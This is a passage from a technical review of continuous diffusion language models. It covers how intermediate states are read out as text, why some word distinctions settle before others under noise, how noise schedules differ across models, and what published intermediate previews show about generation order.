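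These results and *CoDAR*'s can both be right, because they concern different vectors and different targets. ELF's denoiser has already worked the context into each final vector, and the vector's direction is close to that of a single T5 token. *CoDAR* measures recovery of the true tokens, while Du and Ma measure agreement with a decoder, whose choices may be wrong. A low score for a fitted readout is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because the score depends on the amount of fitting data. On LangFlow's states, an affine map matched only 62.62% of the decoder's choices, but 74.15% with eight times as many training positions. Du and Ma traced most of the errors at the smaller size to tokens that were scarce in the fitting data.

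The 2.83% of choices that the ELF maps missed were far from random. The groupings in the table overlap, and the decoder's margin is the gap between its two highest scores.

| Group of tokens in the new ELF texts | Share of positions | Agreement with ELF's decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a digit | 0.9% | 86.08% |
| Seen 1–99 times in fitting | 1.9% | 41.64% |
| Seen at least 100 times in fitting | 98.1% | 98.26% |
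| Never seen in fitting | 0.02% | 0% |
| Decoder's margin below 2 | 1.6% | 38.13% |
| Decoder's margin from 2 to 8 | 3.7% | 69.78% |
| Decoder's margin of 8 or more | 94.7% | 99.22% |

Tokens seen 1–99 times account for nearly two-fifths of all misses. This is a problem for previews because names, technical terms and numbers often carry the content a reader is looking for.

The misses also affect how natural the text is, as measured by its perplexity under another language model. Under GPT-2 Large, perplexity was about 26.3 for the affine readouts, 24.71 for ELF's decoder and 33.17 for cosine lookup. To find out which misses matter, Du and Ma corrected half of them in each text and varied the order. Correcting rare tokens first helped slightly more than correcting tokens at random, by 0.0096 nats per token. Starting where ELF's decoder had the smallest margin did worse than random, by 0.0181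 nats. Correcting numbers first made no clear difference, but a language model's score is a poor test for numbers because a wrong one can reverse the meaning of a sentence and still look natural.

ELF's decoder uses context despite its high agreement with the affine map, though for most tokens in a finished state the vector at the position is enough. Du and Ma tested this on 384 finished sequences by holding eight vectors in each sequence fixed and disturbing only the vectors around them. At a moderate disturbance, the decoder changed its choice at 1.07% of the fixed positions in the base ELF model, 2.44% in a larger one and 2.25% in a distilled one. The affine map's choices could not change, since its input at those positions was the same. The disturbances were artificial, and the percentages don't measure how often context improves a natural text.

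These results concern final states, after the denoiser has settled most of the words. Agreement drops even for final states when they come from a different source. Maps fitted on ordinary ELF text matched 92.59% of choices on the distilled model and 88.99% on a version trained to summarize news. Intermediate estimates differ more fundamentally from finished ones because they average over conflicting texts. Context should matter most there, since neighboring vectors can help show which words belong together. No comparable context test exists for intermediate steps, so the 1–2% figures should not be applied to previews.

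### Fluent words that the estimate did not determine

A stronger decoder usually gives a more readable preview, but some of the improvement can come from the decoder's own knowledge of language. If the vectors carried no information, nearest-embedding lookup would print unrelated or very common words, which would at least look unfinished. An autoregressive decoder could still write a grammatical paragraph, and a reader would have no way to tell that the diffusion model had not yet determined any of it.

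The drinks example shows a milder form. A left-to-right decoder with accurate probabilities picks "hot", at 40%, and then "tea", because tea is the only hot drink left. This text is possible, unlike the word-by-word preview, "hot coffee". But it omits coffee, which has a 60% chance of appearing, and "tea" depends entirely on the 40% guess of "hot". A reader who sees "hot coffee" can at least tell from the error that the answer is still open.

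Sampling repeatedly from a decoder while keeping the vectors fixed measures how much freedom it has in choosing words. *CoDAR* offers the decoder's temperature, which controls the randomness of those choices, as a way to trade fluency against diversity, so one set of vectors can lead to several texts. ELF's decoder has little freedom at the end of sampling. When Du and Ma raised its temperature from 0.4 to 1.5, more than 99.1% of the sampled tokens still matched its top choice. The same test on an intermediate estimate would show which words vary. A word that never varies, like "of" after "in front", could still come from the decoder's knowledge of language rather than from the vectors, so it would be useful to decode the first estimate for the same prompt and compare.

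Fluency scores can't show which readout is more faithful. Du and Ma trained a small two-layer network to imitate ELF's decoder from only 1,024 generated states. Its text had a perplexity of 16.29, better than the 18.25 of ELF's own decoder, but it matched only 73.7% of the decoder's tokens. Its wording was safer and more predictable than the decoder's.

If the goal is to guess the finished text exactly, contextual decoding gives the better preview, "hot tea". But that guess comes partly from the decoder, and it needs checking against finished outputs.

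### What does the model currently predict?

For Plaid and LangFlow, the most direct way to get words is from the token probabilities in the current call. The model computes them from all the noisy vectors, the sampler's next step depends on them through the clean estimate, and no second model is needed to turn them into words. A preview should show at least the top word's probability next to the word. Nearest-embedding lookup on these models discards information for no benefit.

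For ELF, the decoding mode is the natural choice, although strictly it shows which words ELF would output if sampling stopped and this estimate were the final state. Cosine lookup can check the result with little compute. When the two methods agree on a word, the vector at that position already points to it. A disagreement may mean that the decoder used context to resolve a real ambiguity, or that the lookup failed, as it does for some tokens even in finished text.

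CoDAR has no simpler readout to fall back on, because a linear classifier recovers under a third of the tokens. Several sampled decodings of the same estimate would be more informative than one. If they all mention tea but differ in the rest of the sentence, tea is the part of the preview to take seriously.

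## Why some distinctions are settled before others

In the kettle example, the rest of the sentence ruled out "Tuesday" and left a choice between "hot" and "cold". Even without that context, a moderate drop in the noise would have ruled out "Tuesday", long before the noise was low enough to separate "hot" from "cold". The embeddings of "hot" and "Tuesday" are about 1.4 apart and those of "hot" and "cold" about 0.3 apart, so noise that hides the smaller difference can leave the larger one obvious.

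### How much noise hides a difference

Take two words whose embeddings are a distance d apart, and suppose that both are equally likely before the noisy vector is known. The forward process shrinks both embeddings by α_t, so the shrunken versions are α_t d apart. The best guess is the word whose shrunken embedding lies nearer to the noisy vector. This guess is wrong if the noise pushes the vector past the midpoint, a distance of α_t d/2 along the line between the two. Noise along any single line has standard deviation σ_t, however many dimensions the embedding has. The chance of confusing the words is therefore

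P(confusion) = Φ(−α_t d / 2σ_t) = Φ(−d√SNR / 2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A value of 0.5 means a pure guess.

| SNR | d = 1.4, like "hot" and "Tuesday" | d = 0.3, like "hot" and "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| 100 | about 10⁻¹² | 0.07 |

At an SNR of 16, "hot" and "Tuesday" are almost never confused, while the guess between "hot" and "cold" is still wrong more than a quarter of the time. Halving the distance between two words quadruples the SNR needed to tell them apart equally well. "Hot" and "cold" need about 22 times the SNR that "hot" and "Tuesday" do.

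The formula compares only two tokens, but a vocabulary contains many more. If all 131,071 other tokens in Sigma's table lay 1.4 from the right one, each would have about a 0.26% chance of looking like the better match at an SNR of 16. On average, more than 300 of them would. The noisy vector at one position can therefore rule out nearly the whole vocabulary and still leave hundreds of candidates for the model to narrow down using context.

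The same formula applies to two complete texts, with d as the distance between their full sequences of embeddings. The square of d is the sum of the squared distances at each position. If two candidate answers differ in a single word, and the embeddings of the two options are 0.3 apart, the choice between them stays uncertain until late. If they differ in 20 words, each 1.4 apart, the full sequences are 6.3 apart. The chance of confusing them at an SNR of 1 is then only 0.1%, although any one of those words would still be uncertain on its own. A choice that affects nearly every word, such as whether the answer is in English or French, can therefore become clear very early. Adding "not" may reverse the meaning of an answer, but it changes too few words for the distances to add up in this way.

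This effect is weaker for broad alternatives than for two fixed texts. An answer about tea and an answer about coffee can each take many forms, and averaging over those forms blurs the difference between the two answers. The effect still gives some reason to expect a text's subject to emerge before its wording when the subject influences many words.

### Context and word frequency

Two words are rarely equally likely in advance. The formula in *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* multiplies the evidence from the noisy vector by a prior probability, which can include whatever the prompt and the other positions suggest. Let r be the prior odds in favor of the right word over its rival. If the two embeddings have equal length, the logarithm of the final odds is ln r plus the evidence from the noisy vector. That evidence has an average of d²·SNR/2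 and a standard deviation of d√SNR. The rival wins when the total is negative, so

P(confusion) = Φ(−d√SNR/2 − ln r / (d√SNR))

With even odds, ln r is zero and the earlier formula returns.

Suppose the rest of the sentence favors "hot" over "cold" by 9 to 1. If "hot" is right, the guess is wrong about 1% of the time at SNRs of both 16 and 100. If "cold" is right, the guess is wrong 89% of the time at 16 and 22% of the time at 100. Averaged over both cases at those odds, context cuts the error at an SNR of 16 from 27% to 10%. But the guess is then almost always the expected word, so an unexpected word takes longer to appear than it would without context.

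On average, the evidence for an unexpected word outweighs the prior odds against it once the SNR passes 2 ln(1/r)/d², where r is the prior odds in the word's favor and d is the distance between its embedding and the expected word's. For "cold", at 9 to 1 against, this threshold is about 49. For a rare word competing with a neighbor 1,000 times as common, it is about 154 if their embeddings are 0.3 apart and about 7 if they are 1.4 apart. Names and technical terms are therefore likely to emerge late when their embeddings are close to those of common words, and until then the preview may show the common word.

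Distinctions between words with similar embeddings tend to be settled late, but context can settle them early. "Is" and "are" may have similar embeddings, but once the subject is clearly "the kettle", grammar determines the choice at almost any noise level. The prior odds of each word, given its context, also change during sampling because the noise falls at the other positions too.

### What the embedding table groups together

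For a single word, distance between embeddings produces a coarse-to-fine order only if some words are much closer together than others. In Lee and colleagues' one-hot embeddings, every pair of words is √2 apart, so the formula gives the same chance of confusion for "hot" and "cold" as for "hot" and "Tuesday". Any order among the words then has to come from context and frequency.

When an embedding table places words in groups, the group becomes clear before the word does, so an early estimate reveals what the words in that group have in common. An early estimate of "hot" reveals the subject if the word sits near "kettle" and "boil", but if it sits near "cold", "green" and "late", the estimate reveals that the word is an adjective and little about its meaning.

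The available evidence points towards grammar. Li and colleagues found part-of-speech clusters in Diffusion-LM's embeddings. For RePlaid, Yang and colleagues labeled each token with its most frequent part of speech in held-out web text and plotted the learned embeddings with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points in two dimensions. The plot also showed clusters by part of speech, even though each embedding has only 16 numbers. Both plots are limited as evidence about order. t-SNE preserves neighborhoods better than the distances between clusters, so d can't be measured from them. Coloring by part of speech can also reveal only that kind of grouping, and smaller clusters by topic may exist inside the larger ones.

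Learning the embedding table greatly improves prediction. When Yang and colleagues froze RePlaid's embeddings at random values, its perplexity bound on OpenWebText rose from 22.1 to 39.4. Removing any other component they tested raised it to no more than 24.4. In a random table, words have arbitrary neighbors. "Hot" might sit beside "parliament", and the noise would then hide the difference between those two words for longest. The team claims only that training on the likelihood bound produces the part-of-speech structure, not that this structure causes the better predictions.

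The training loss also affects how many directions the embeddings use. In RePlaid's learned table, about seven of the 16 principal components (directions ranked by how much the embeddings vary along them) account for 90% of the variance. Adding a cross-entropy loss spread the embeddings over more directions and worsened the perplexity bound from 22.1 to 26.1. LangFlow, which trains on cross-entropy alone, also uses more directions than a version of RePlaid with embeddings of the same size. This is consistent with cross-entropy pushing embeddings apart, while squared error is easiest to lower when they are close together.

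Variance was more concentrated in Sigma, where Yang and colleagues found that the first five components came to hold more than 90% of it during training. They suspect that the squared-error loss causes this concentration, and that it makes tokens easier to confuse when the sampler takes few steps or the arithmetic is imprecise.

A rough calculation illustrates the effect of crowding. If 131,072 points are scattered at random over a sphere of radius 1, a typical point's nearest neighbor is about 0.55 away in 16 dimensions and about 0.08 away in five. At an SNR of 100, the chance of confusing such neighbors is 0.3% in 16 dimensions and 34% in five. Sigma's collapse was only partial, so its neighbors were probably farther apart than 0.08, but crowding would still make them easier to confuse. In a collapsed embedding table, the prediction may settle on a broad group of words at the usual time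 but not on the exact word until the noise is almost gone.

To fix this, the team added a penalty that pushes the whole table to spread evenly over the sphere, and a repulsion term that separates very close pairs. This changed the geometry substantially but barely affected perplexity. The 8B model's average on six mathematics and coding benchmarks rose from 66.72% to 70.18% with 32 steps per block, and from 69.67% to 71.16% with 256 steps. The larger gain with fewer steps fits the team's explanation, although they also made other small changes to the training.

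Some grouping remains even when the embeddings are spread evenly. Most pairs of random points in 16 dimensions are roughly 1.2 to 1.6 apart, but each point still has some much closer neighbors, and training can put related words there. The regularized Sigma should therefore show a milder coarse-to-fine order at each position than the collapsed version.

### Why images differ from text

Image diffusion models settle features in a more dependable order. An image can be broken down into patterns of different spatial frequencies, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. In natural photographs, the power of these patterns is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the frequency, while Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. A pattern ten times as fine therefore has about a hundredth of the power and needs about a hundred times the SNR to stand out. As the noise falls,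 the layout of a picture appears first, then the shapes, then the texture. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the internal activations of the image generator PixArt-α at different denoising steps and supports the established view that generation runs from coarse to fine.

Dieleman and colleagues point out that "high frequency content" has no comparable meaning in language, although they mention one attempt to define representations of text at several scales. It's possible to separate slow changes in the embeddings along a sentence from fast ones. But if neighboring words have unrelated embeddings, the slow and fast changes have equal power, and noise hides them all at the same rate. Topic and style may add some power to the slow changes, but nothing guarantees that these dominate, because the embeddings are learned, whereas a pixel's brightness depends on the light and objects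 in the scene.

Fine detail also matters less in a picture than in text. The usual training setup for image models gives it less weight than likelihood training would, which Dieleman and colleagues say suits human perception. A slightly wrong texture in a photograph of a kettle is hard to notice. The equivalent in a recipe might be a wrong digit in the oven temperature, which changes only one token, and that token could be among the last to settle.

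### What "halfway through" means

With an ideal network, small steps and one noise level shared by all positions, the noise schedule changes how many steps the sampler takes near a given SNR, but not which distinctions the noise hides there. The same distinction can therefore be settled a tenth of the way through one model's run and nine-tenths of the way through another's.

Diffusion-LM uses a fixed formula, the square-root schedule:

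α_t² = 1 − √(t/T + s)

Here t counts the steps up to T = 2,000, and s = 0.0001 sets the noise level at the clean end. The formula adds noise rapidly at first, because a little noise rarely changes which word is nearest and removing it is too easy a task. The SNR falls from 99 to 5.3 in the first 50 steps and to 0.41 by the halfway point. Generation runs in the opposite direction, so it reaches an SNR of 5.3 only 50 steps before the end of a full run. The schedule made less difference once the network predicted the clean embeddings directly.

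Later models fit the schedule to the data. Dieleman and colleagues introduced time warping, which spaces the noise levels so that the uncertainty of the token predictions changes at a constant rate. During training, they record the cross-entropy at each noise level and fit a rising curve of 100 straight segments to it. Noise levels where the curve is steep then get more training examples and sampling steps. Most of these go to intermediate noise levels, because the task is easy to learn at both extremes.

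Chen and colleagues apply the same principle to LangFlow, because the evenly spaced times common in image models would put four-fifths of the steps where the loss is already nearly zero. They plotted the remaining uncertainty H against γ, the logarithm of 1/SNR, and found that it closely followed a Gumbel curve:

H(γ) = H_∞ exp(−exp(−(γ − μ)/β))

H_∞ is the uncertainty at pure noise, and μ and β set the position and width of the curve. LangFlow learns all three during training and places its sampling steps so that each step removes the same share of H_∞. This lowered generative perplexity from about 1,000 to 154.2.

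Equal shares do not always work best. LangFlow solved 61.05% of hard Sudoku puzzles with the learned curve and 76.00% with a curve fixed at μ = 4.7 and β = 1. The fixed curve's halfway point has an SNR of about 0.006, which makes it far noisier than Diffusion-LM's.

RePlaid reaches a similar result by a different route. It learns the schedule that minimizes the variance of the training loss across noise levels, and that variance is zero when the loss is the same at every time t. A known identity in information theory links the squared error of an ideal estimate to the rate at which noise destroys information. A constant loss, κ, therefore means that the information in the noisy state falls in a straight line as t increases. Yang and colleagues show that the ideal network's cross-entropy, summed over positions, is then

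CE(t) = H(x) − I(x; z_0) + κt + TC(x | z_t)

H(x) is the entropy of the text, and I(x; z_0) is the information about the text in the least noisy state. TC is the total correlation, the uncertainty added by predicting each word separately. TC shrinks as the noise falls, so the uncertainty in a word-by-word preview falls somewhat faster than the information about the text grows. Even so, the cross-entropy in trained models was close to a straight line.

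The line stayed nearly straight even when the team froze the embeddings, which raised perplexity from 24.9 to 45.1 in models trained for 250,000 steps. The schedule produces a smooth decline in uncertainty whatever the embeddings encode, so the decline is not evidence that the model moves from general meaning to exact wording.

| Model | What changes by about the same amount at each step | Halfway through sampling |
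|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM | Nothing in particular; the noise follows a fixed formula | The SNR is 0.41 |
| CDCD | Uncertainty of the token predictions | About half the uncertainty remains |
| LangFlow | Uncertainty of the token predictions | About half the uncertainty remains |
| RePlaid | Information about the text in the noisy state | About half the information has arrived |
| Sigma, 32 DDIM steps | Logarithm of the SNR | The SNR is the geometric mean of its first and last values |

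Comparing previews at equal SNR doesn't solve the problem, because the models use embeddings of different lengths. Dieleman and colleagues scale their 256-number embeddings to a length of 16, so two at right angles are 22.6 apart. At an SNR of 1, the chance of confusing them is practically zero and the network can identify every token, so they train only with noise from 1 to 300 times the typical size of a coordinate. Even when the noise is 10 times that size, the chance of confusion is only 13%. For two embeddings of length 1 at right angles, as in RePlaid or Sigma, the chance is 24% at an SNR of 1.

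The same effect probably explains why LangFlow and RePlaid concentrate their steps at opposite ends of the SNR scale. Most of LangFlow's uncertainty disappears below an SNR of 0.0625, while much of RePlaid's learned schedule is near clean data. If LangFlow's embeddings had length 1, no two could be more than 2 apart, and even two that far apart would be confused 40% of the time at that SNR, so its embeddings are presumably much longer. Comparing models by the uncertainty left in their token predictions is fairer than comparing them by step number or SNR.

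### Giving each word its own noise level

In all the schedules above, the positions being generated share one noise level. A sampler that gives some positions less noise than others can control which words become clear first.

Discrete stochastic localization, the framework behind DSL-LLaDA, allows any combination of noise levels across positions. It rescales the noisy vector at each position to y = α_t z/σ_t². For embeddings of length 1, the evidence for token v is exp(y·e_v), with no separate term for the SNR. The direction of y favors certain tokens, and its length determines how strongly. An ideal network therefore doesn't need the noise level as an input, and one network can process a sentence in which every token has a different noise level.

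*Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* illustrates this with a toy sequence of five tokens. At one moment, the first token has an SNR of 0, equivalent to a mask, and the others range from 1.0 to 24.3. For words 1.4 apart, the confusion formula gives a 24% chance of error at an SNR of 1.0 and 0.03% at 24.3. The sampler can also add noise back to a word without calling the denoiser, then refine the word again. With an ideal network, the order in which words become clear does not affect the distribution of finished texts, so the sampler could settle the nouns first or work from right to left.

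*Clock Diffusion* (Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues, 2026) imposes a left-to-right order. Each position has a local clock that runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (clean), and the clocks start at different times. In the sliding-window version, the clocks of neighboring positions differ by 1/S, where S is the number of tokens in the window. With a window of 32 tokens, the first token is almost clean when the sixteenth is about halfway and the last is barely distinguishable from noise. When the first token finishes, the sampler fixes it and the window moves one position to the right. Halfway through the run, roughly the first half of the text is final and most of the rest is still pure noise. The predicted clean text in the window would therefore be reliable on the left and vague on the right, regardless of which tokens the embedding table groups together.

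If all positions in a block follow the same denoising schedule and each block starts only after the previous one is finished, the model generates text block by block, as Sigma does. Sigma imposes no order within a block, and Yang and colleagues observed a weaker left-to-right tendency there than in masked models that first fill in the tokens they predict most confidently.

In tests by Schiff and colleagues, a stronger left-to-right order improved likelihood. On OpenWebText, the perplexity bound fell from 21.1 with a window of 64 tokens to 20.6 with 16 and 19.5 with 4. A retrained RePlaid, which denoises the whole text together, had a bound of 21.3. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, small models with a sliding window of 32 solved 59.6%, against 54.3% with blocks of the same size and 44.5% for RePlaid. Results on summarization were less consistent, and blocks did slightly better than the sliding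 window at a size of 64. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up flexibility in the order of writing, which could matter for material without a strong left-to-right structure.

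## What the intermediate texts look like

Several papers print texts from partway through a diffusion run and describe them as a steady refinement. This can mean that the general meaning appears before the exact wording, that easy or frequent words appear before rare ones, or that words at earlier positions appear before those at later ones. Each would make a preview useful in a different way.

### Three claims about order

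Suppose that a run will end with the sentence "My sister poured the tea before the guests arrived". Under each claim, a preview from the middle of the run might look like this:

| Claim | Possible preview |
|---|---|
| Meaning first: general meaning before exact wording | My brother served the coffee before the visitors came |
| Frequent first: easy or common words before rare ones | My the and the the before the the was |
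| Left to right: earlier positions before later ones | My sister poured the of the and the was |

All three previews have four of the nine words right, so counting correct words can't distinguish the claims. The meaning-first and frequent-first previews have the same four words right and differ only in their wrong words, which are close in meaning to the right ones in the meaning-first preview and fillers in the frequent-first preview.

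A meaning-first order would most help someone who reads previews to stop a harmful answer early. A left-to-right order would give them a reliable opening, much as an autoregressive model does. A frequent-first order would help them least, because the words that make an answer dangerous are often rare.

More than one claim can be true of the same run, and the claims are hard to separate in ordinary English. Questions often begin with common words such as "how do I", so frequent-first and left-to-right orders look alike. General words also tend to be more common than specific ones. In theory, the frequent-first claim has the broadest support, because an ideal estimate decodes to common tokens at high noise. The meaning-first claim depends more on which words have similar embeddings.

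### Three paraphrased questions

*SeqDiffuSeq* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), which extends Diffusion-LM to tasks with an input text, gives the most detailed published examples. One part of the network encodes a question, and another denoises a paraphrase of it over 2,000 steps. The three example inputs were "How do I read and find my YouTube comments?", "How do I use Twitter as a business source?" and "What is the funniest joke you know?" The table leaves out the start, end and padding markers.

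| Steps completed | YouTube question | Twitter question | Joke question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | how do i read in ? ? ? | how can i use ? ? ? a ? ? ? | what is the tot the you ? a ? |
| 800 | how do i read my a the ? | how can i use ? ? as a business ? ? | what is the fun ? t joke you ' for ? in ? |
| 1,200 | how do i read my youtube comments ? | how can i use ? twitter as a business source ? | what is the funniest joke you 've ever know ? |
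| 1,600 | no change | no change | no change |
| 2,000 | no change | how can i use twitter twitter as a business source ? | no change |

In the YouTube run, the first four words are in place by step 400, followed by "in" and a row of question marks. At step 800, six of the eight tokens match the final text, but "a the" still appears where "youtube comments" will be. The sentence is complete by step 1,200 and does not change in the remaining 800 steps.

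These examples fit the frequent-first claim better than the meaning-first one. The early texts mostly leave the content out, even though "YouTube" and "Twitter" were in the input from the start and the outputs nearly copy that input. "A the" and a question mark do not roughly convey "youtube comments" and "twitter". Frequent words only tend to come first. In the third run, "joke" appears by step 800, before the more common word "ever".

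Yuan and colleagues conclude that the process seems to run from left to right. The YouTube run fits this, but it also fits an order in which frequent words appear first, because its common words are at the beginning. The Twitter run distinguishes between the two orders, because by step 800 it has "as a business" while the two positions to the left of that phrase still hold question marks. One of them stays a question mark until after step 1,600 and becomes a second "twitter" in the last visible change of the run.

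Some of the left-to-right tendency also comes from model design. SeqDiffuSeq learns a separate noise schedule for each position, adjusted so that the difficulty of denoising rises evenly over time. At any given step, these schedules give earlier positions less noise than later ones. Replacing them with Diffusion-LM's fixed schedule lowered scores by an average of 2.29 points on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text. Decoding intermediate texts from that version would show how much of the left-to-right tendency remains when all positions have the same noise level.

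Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the model decides the text's length early and never moves the end marker afterwards. This holds for the YouTube and Twitter questions, where the marker is in its final place by step 400. But the joke ends in padding at step 400, and by step 800 words and an end marker have replaced that padding. A preview's length can therefore also be wrong until at least a fifth of the way through.

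It is unclear whether the team decoded the noisy state or the clean estimate. The column of texts is headed z^t, which is closest to the paper's symbol for the noisy state, z_t, while the symbol for the clean estimate has a hat. If the texts do come from the noisy state, a wrong word may reflect noise left in the vector, as "Tuesday" did in the kettle example. The clean estimate might then have contained "youtube comments" well before step 1,200, and the examples would make the model seem to settle later than it did. The repeated question marks look more like averages than noise, since independent noise at each position would usually produce different words, but a few tokens with unusually short embeddings could also cause that repetition.

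### Noise that makes easy words come first

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built an easy-first generation order into Masked-Diffuse LM, the model presented in *A Cheaper and Better Diffusion Language Model with Soft-Masked Noise*. They score the importance of each word in a training sentence, sort the words into three groups and add Gaussian noise to the most important group first. Generation reverses this process, so the least important words should appear first.

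The model writes short restaurant descriptions in 500 steps. In one example, the text after 100 steps contains only "is an" and "restaurant", with blanks for the other words. After 300 steps it reads "The … is an Indian restaurant", and at the end the blank becomes "Mill". The model fills in the name last although it is the second word, so it does not write this example from left to right.

The example shows that training can impose an easy-first order. It isn't evidence that ordinary diffusion models have one, because their noise treats all words alike. Easy words also need not be grammatical words. All the training texts describe restaurants, so a reader could have guessed the noun "restaurant" before the run began, even though it seems to reveal the subject.

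The team's ablation suggests that the order in which words are noised matters. The task was to write a sentence containing a given detail, such as Japanese food. Accuracy was 75.3% with ordinary Gaussian noise on every word, 78.8% when the model noised words in a random order, and 81.6% when it used the importance score. It is less clear that the gain comes from putting easy words first. The score combines tf-idf, which is high for words that are frequent in a sentence but rare in the whole collection, with an entropy term, −p log p, where p is the word's share of all words in the collection.

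Chen, Zhang and colleagues intend the entropy term to be high for informative words, but for almost any real vocabulary the printed formula gives rarer words lower values. A word that makes up 5% of the collection gets 0.15, and a word that makes up 0.1% gets 0.007. Used alone, this term should noise common words first and so generate them last, yet accuracy was still 81.1%. Unless the code differs from the formula, generating the rarer, harder words first worked almost as well as using the combined score.

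### Approximate words in ELF and LangFlow

ELF's wrong words are more informative than SeqDiffuSeq's. Hu and colleagues show four decoded predictions from one run, starting at pure noise and ending with the finished text. The first repeats words such as "building", "played" and "bit" rather than the common tokens expected at pure noise, perhaps because ELF's decoding mode behaves unpredictably so early in a run.

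By the second prediction, the text already has the outline of the final version, which describes some results and a reaction to watching games. Seven of the 16 legible words and punctuation marks are correct from that prediction on. The table shows the other nine.

| Second prediction | Third prediction | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| was | were | were |
| ab | flat | particularly |
| disturbing | striking | striking |
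| EFuture | Immediately | Immediately |
| watching | watched | watching |
| various | the | the |
| pretty | pretty | very |
| fierce | determined | concerned |
| withLI | with | about |

Hu and colleagues describe this run as forming meaningful phrases first, then improving the grammar and word choice. The subject does appear early, which supports a modest version of the meaning-first claim, but the later changes also alter the meaning. The results go from "disturbing" to "striking", and the narrator goes from "fierce" to "determined" to "concerned". A reader of the second prediction would know that someone is reacting to some games but would misunderstand the reaction.

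Most of the wrong words have the same grammatical role as the words that replace them. For example, "fierce" and "concerned" are both adjectives, and "with" and "about" are both prepositions. Only "was" and "pretty" mean nearly the same as their replacements. So in this example, the part of speech often becomes clear before the word itself. The embedding tables of Diffusion-LM and RePlaid cluster words by part of speech, which would favor the same pattern, although ELF's vectors come from T5 rather than from such a table.

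"Watching" is right in the second prediction, wrong in the third and right again at the end. A correct word in one prediction can therefore still change later, and you can't tell from a single prediction which words will change.

In an example from LangFlow, both meaning and frequency affect the predictions for a single word. Chen and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a sentence in which the true word was "run" and tracked the network's probabilities. As the noise grew, the probability moved from "run" to related words such as "go", and then to frequent words such as "is", "and" and "the". Generation removes noise, so common fillers would come first, then a word of similar meaning, then the exact word. The claim that frequent words come first would therefore describe the noisiest steps, and the claim that meaning comes first would describe the steps after them.

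That interpretation depends on why "go" appears as an intermediate word. It is close to "run" in meaning, but it is also a verb and a more common word, so grammar or frequency could explain its position just as well. A less common related word, such as "sprint", would separate these explanations. The example also comes from adding noise to a real sentence. When a model generates new text, there is no true word at the start, and "go" might be the final choice.

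Li and colleagues also warn that rounding the estimate to actual words may be a poor idea in the early steps of Diffusion-LM, because the model "hasn't figured out what words to commit to". But they found that rounding at every step did little harm. This may be because their sampler adds so much new noise in the early steps that the estimate has little influence on later ones.

### Order within Sigma's blocks

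Yang and colleagues measured the left-to-right tendency over many texts. They used a 3B version of Sigma without the penalty that spreads out the embeddings, and sampled each block of 32 tokens in 256 DDPM steps. For each position, they recorded the commitment step. They defined it more strictly than usual, as the first step from which the final token remains the most probable, with a probability of at least 0.9, until the end of the run.

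They then ranked the 32 positions in each block by commitment step and averaged the ranks over blocks and documents. The average rank would rise from 1 at the first position to 32 at the last if the order were strictly left to right, and would be about the same at every position if there were no overall order. Sigma showed less left-to-right bias than masked diffusion that fills in the most confident tokens first.

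The difference makes sense because a masked sampler has to choose which blanks to fill, while Sigma updates every position in a block at every step. For the masked sampler, the easiest blanks are often next to finished text. Filling one makes its neighbor easier, so the finished text tends to grow from the left.

Average ranks can hide a strong order in individual blocks. If half the blocks settled from left to right and the other half from right to left, the average rank would be the same at every position. Ranks also don't show how many steps separate the commitments. A position gets the same rank whether it commits one step or 100 steps after its neighbor, as long as no other position commits in between.

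The probability threshold also affects the ranking. Suppose one word leads from step 20 with a probability of 80% but doesn't reach the 90% threshold until step 200. Another word first appears at step 150, with a probability of 95%. The second word ranks earlier, even though the first appeared in the previews 130 steps sooner. The analysis measures when a word's probability reaches the threshold, which can be much later than when the right word first appears.

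The same data could also test the claim that frequent words settle before rare ones, by comparing the commitment steps of common and rare words at the same position.

### Testing whether meaning comes first

The meaning-first claim is harder to test, because a preview that shares many words with the final text will usually also resemble it in meaning. Testing it requires checking whether the preview is closer in meaning to the final text than its correct words alone would make it.

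One way to find out is to compare each preview with corrupted texts that have the same words right. Take a preview and the finished text from the same run, and keep every word in the preview that is already correct. Replace each wrong word with a random word of the same part of speech and similar frequency, and repeat this many times to get a set of controls. Then use a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning, to compute

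excess similarity = sim(preview, final text) − average of sim(control, final text)

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. For the preview "My brother served the coffee before the visitors came", one control might be "My window carried the engine before the mountains slept". Both have the same four words right, but the preview should score much higher. For the preview full of fillers, the controls would be full of other fillers, and the excess would be close to zero. The meaning-first claim predicts a clear excess early in the run, shrinking to zero as the last wrong words disappear.

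A prompt complicates the test because it can supply the topic before any denoising. Comparing the preview with finished texts generated from the same prompt but different random seeds would control for this. If the preview is no closer to its own final text than to the others, its meaning comes from the prompt.

The test should use the network's own token probabilities where they exist, because nearest-embedding lookup can add related words that the model never predicted. Sentence encoders learn mostly from fluent text, so their scores for broken previews may be unreliable. They also often rate two sentences as similar when only one contains "not". A positive result would be better evidence that a preview has the right topic than that it has the right answer.

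No published study appears to have made this comparison. The printed examples are a poor substitute because they are few and the teams chose which ones to show. One example can refute a strict rule, as the Twitter question does for left-to-right order in SeqDiffuSeq, but it can't show how often a pattern occurs. The examples also conflict on the meaning-first claim, since SeqDiffuSeq's early texts have fillers where ELF's have words of the right kind.

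In the closest experiment, *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) added Gaussian noise to the prompt's embedding during a short window of steps, placed at different points in the run. It did this for 100 prompts and measured how the finished texts changed, using a sentence encoder for meaning and BLEU for wording. Early noise changed the meaning much more than late noise, which mainly affected the wording.

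This is what we would expect if the meaning-first claim is true, but there is a simpler explanation. An early disturbance has more steps to grow, so it may produce a text that shares few words with the original, and such texts usually differ in meaning too. Comparing early and late disturbances that caused the same change in BLEU would remove this effect. Even then, the experiment would show when the final text's meaning becomes hard to change, not when that meaning becomes readable in the predicted text. For example, a run could already be very likely to end in a story about tea while its predicted text was still just "the" repeated.

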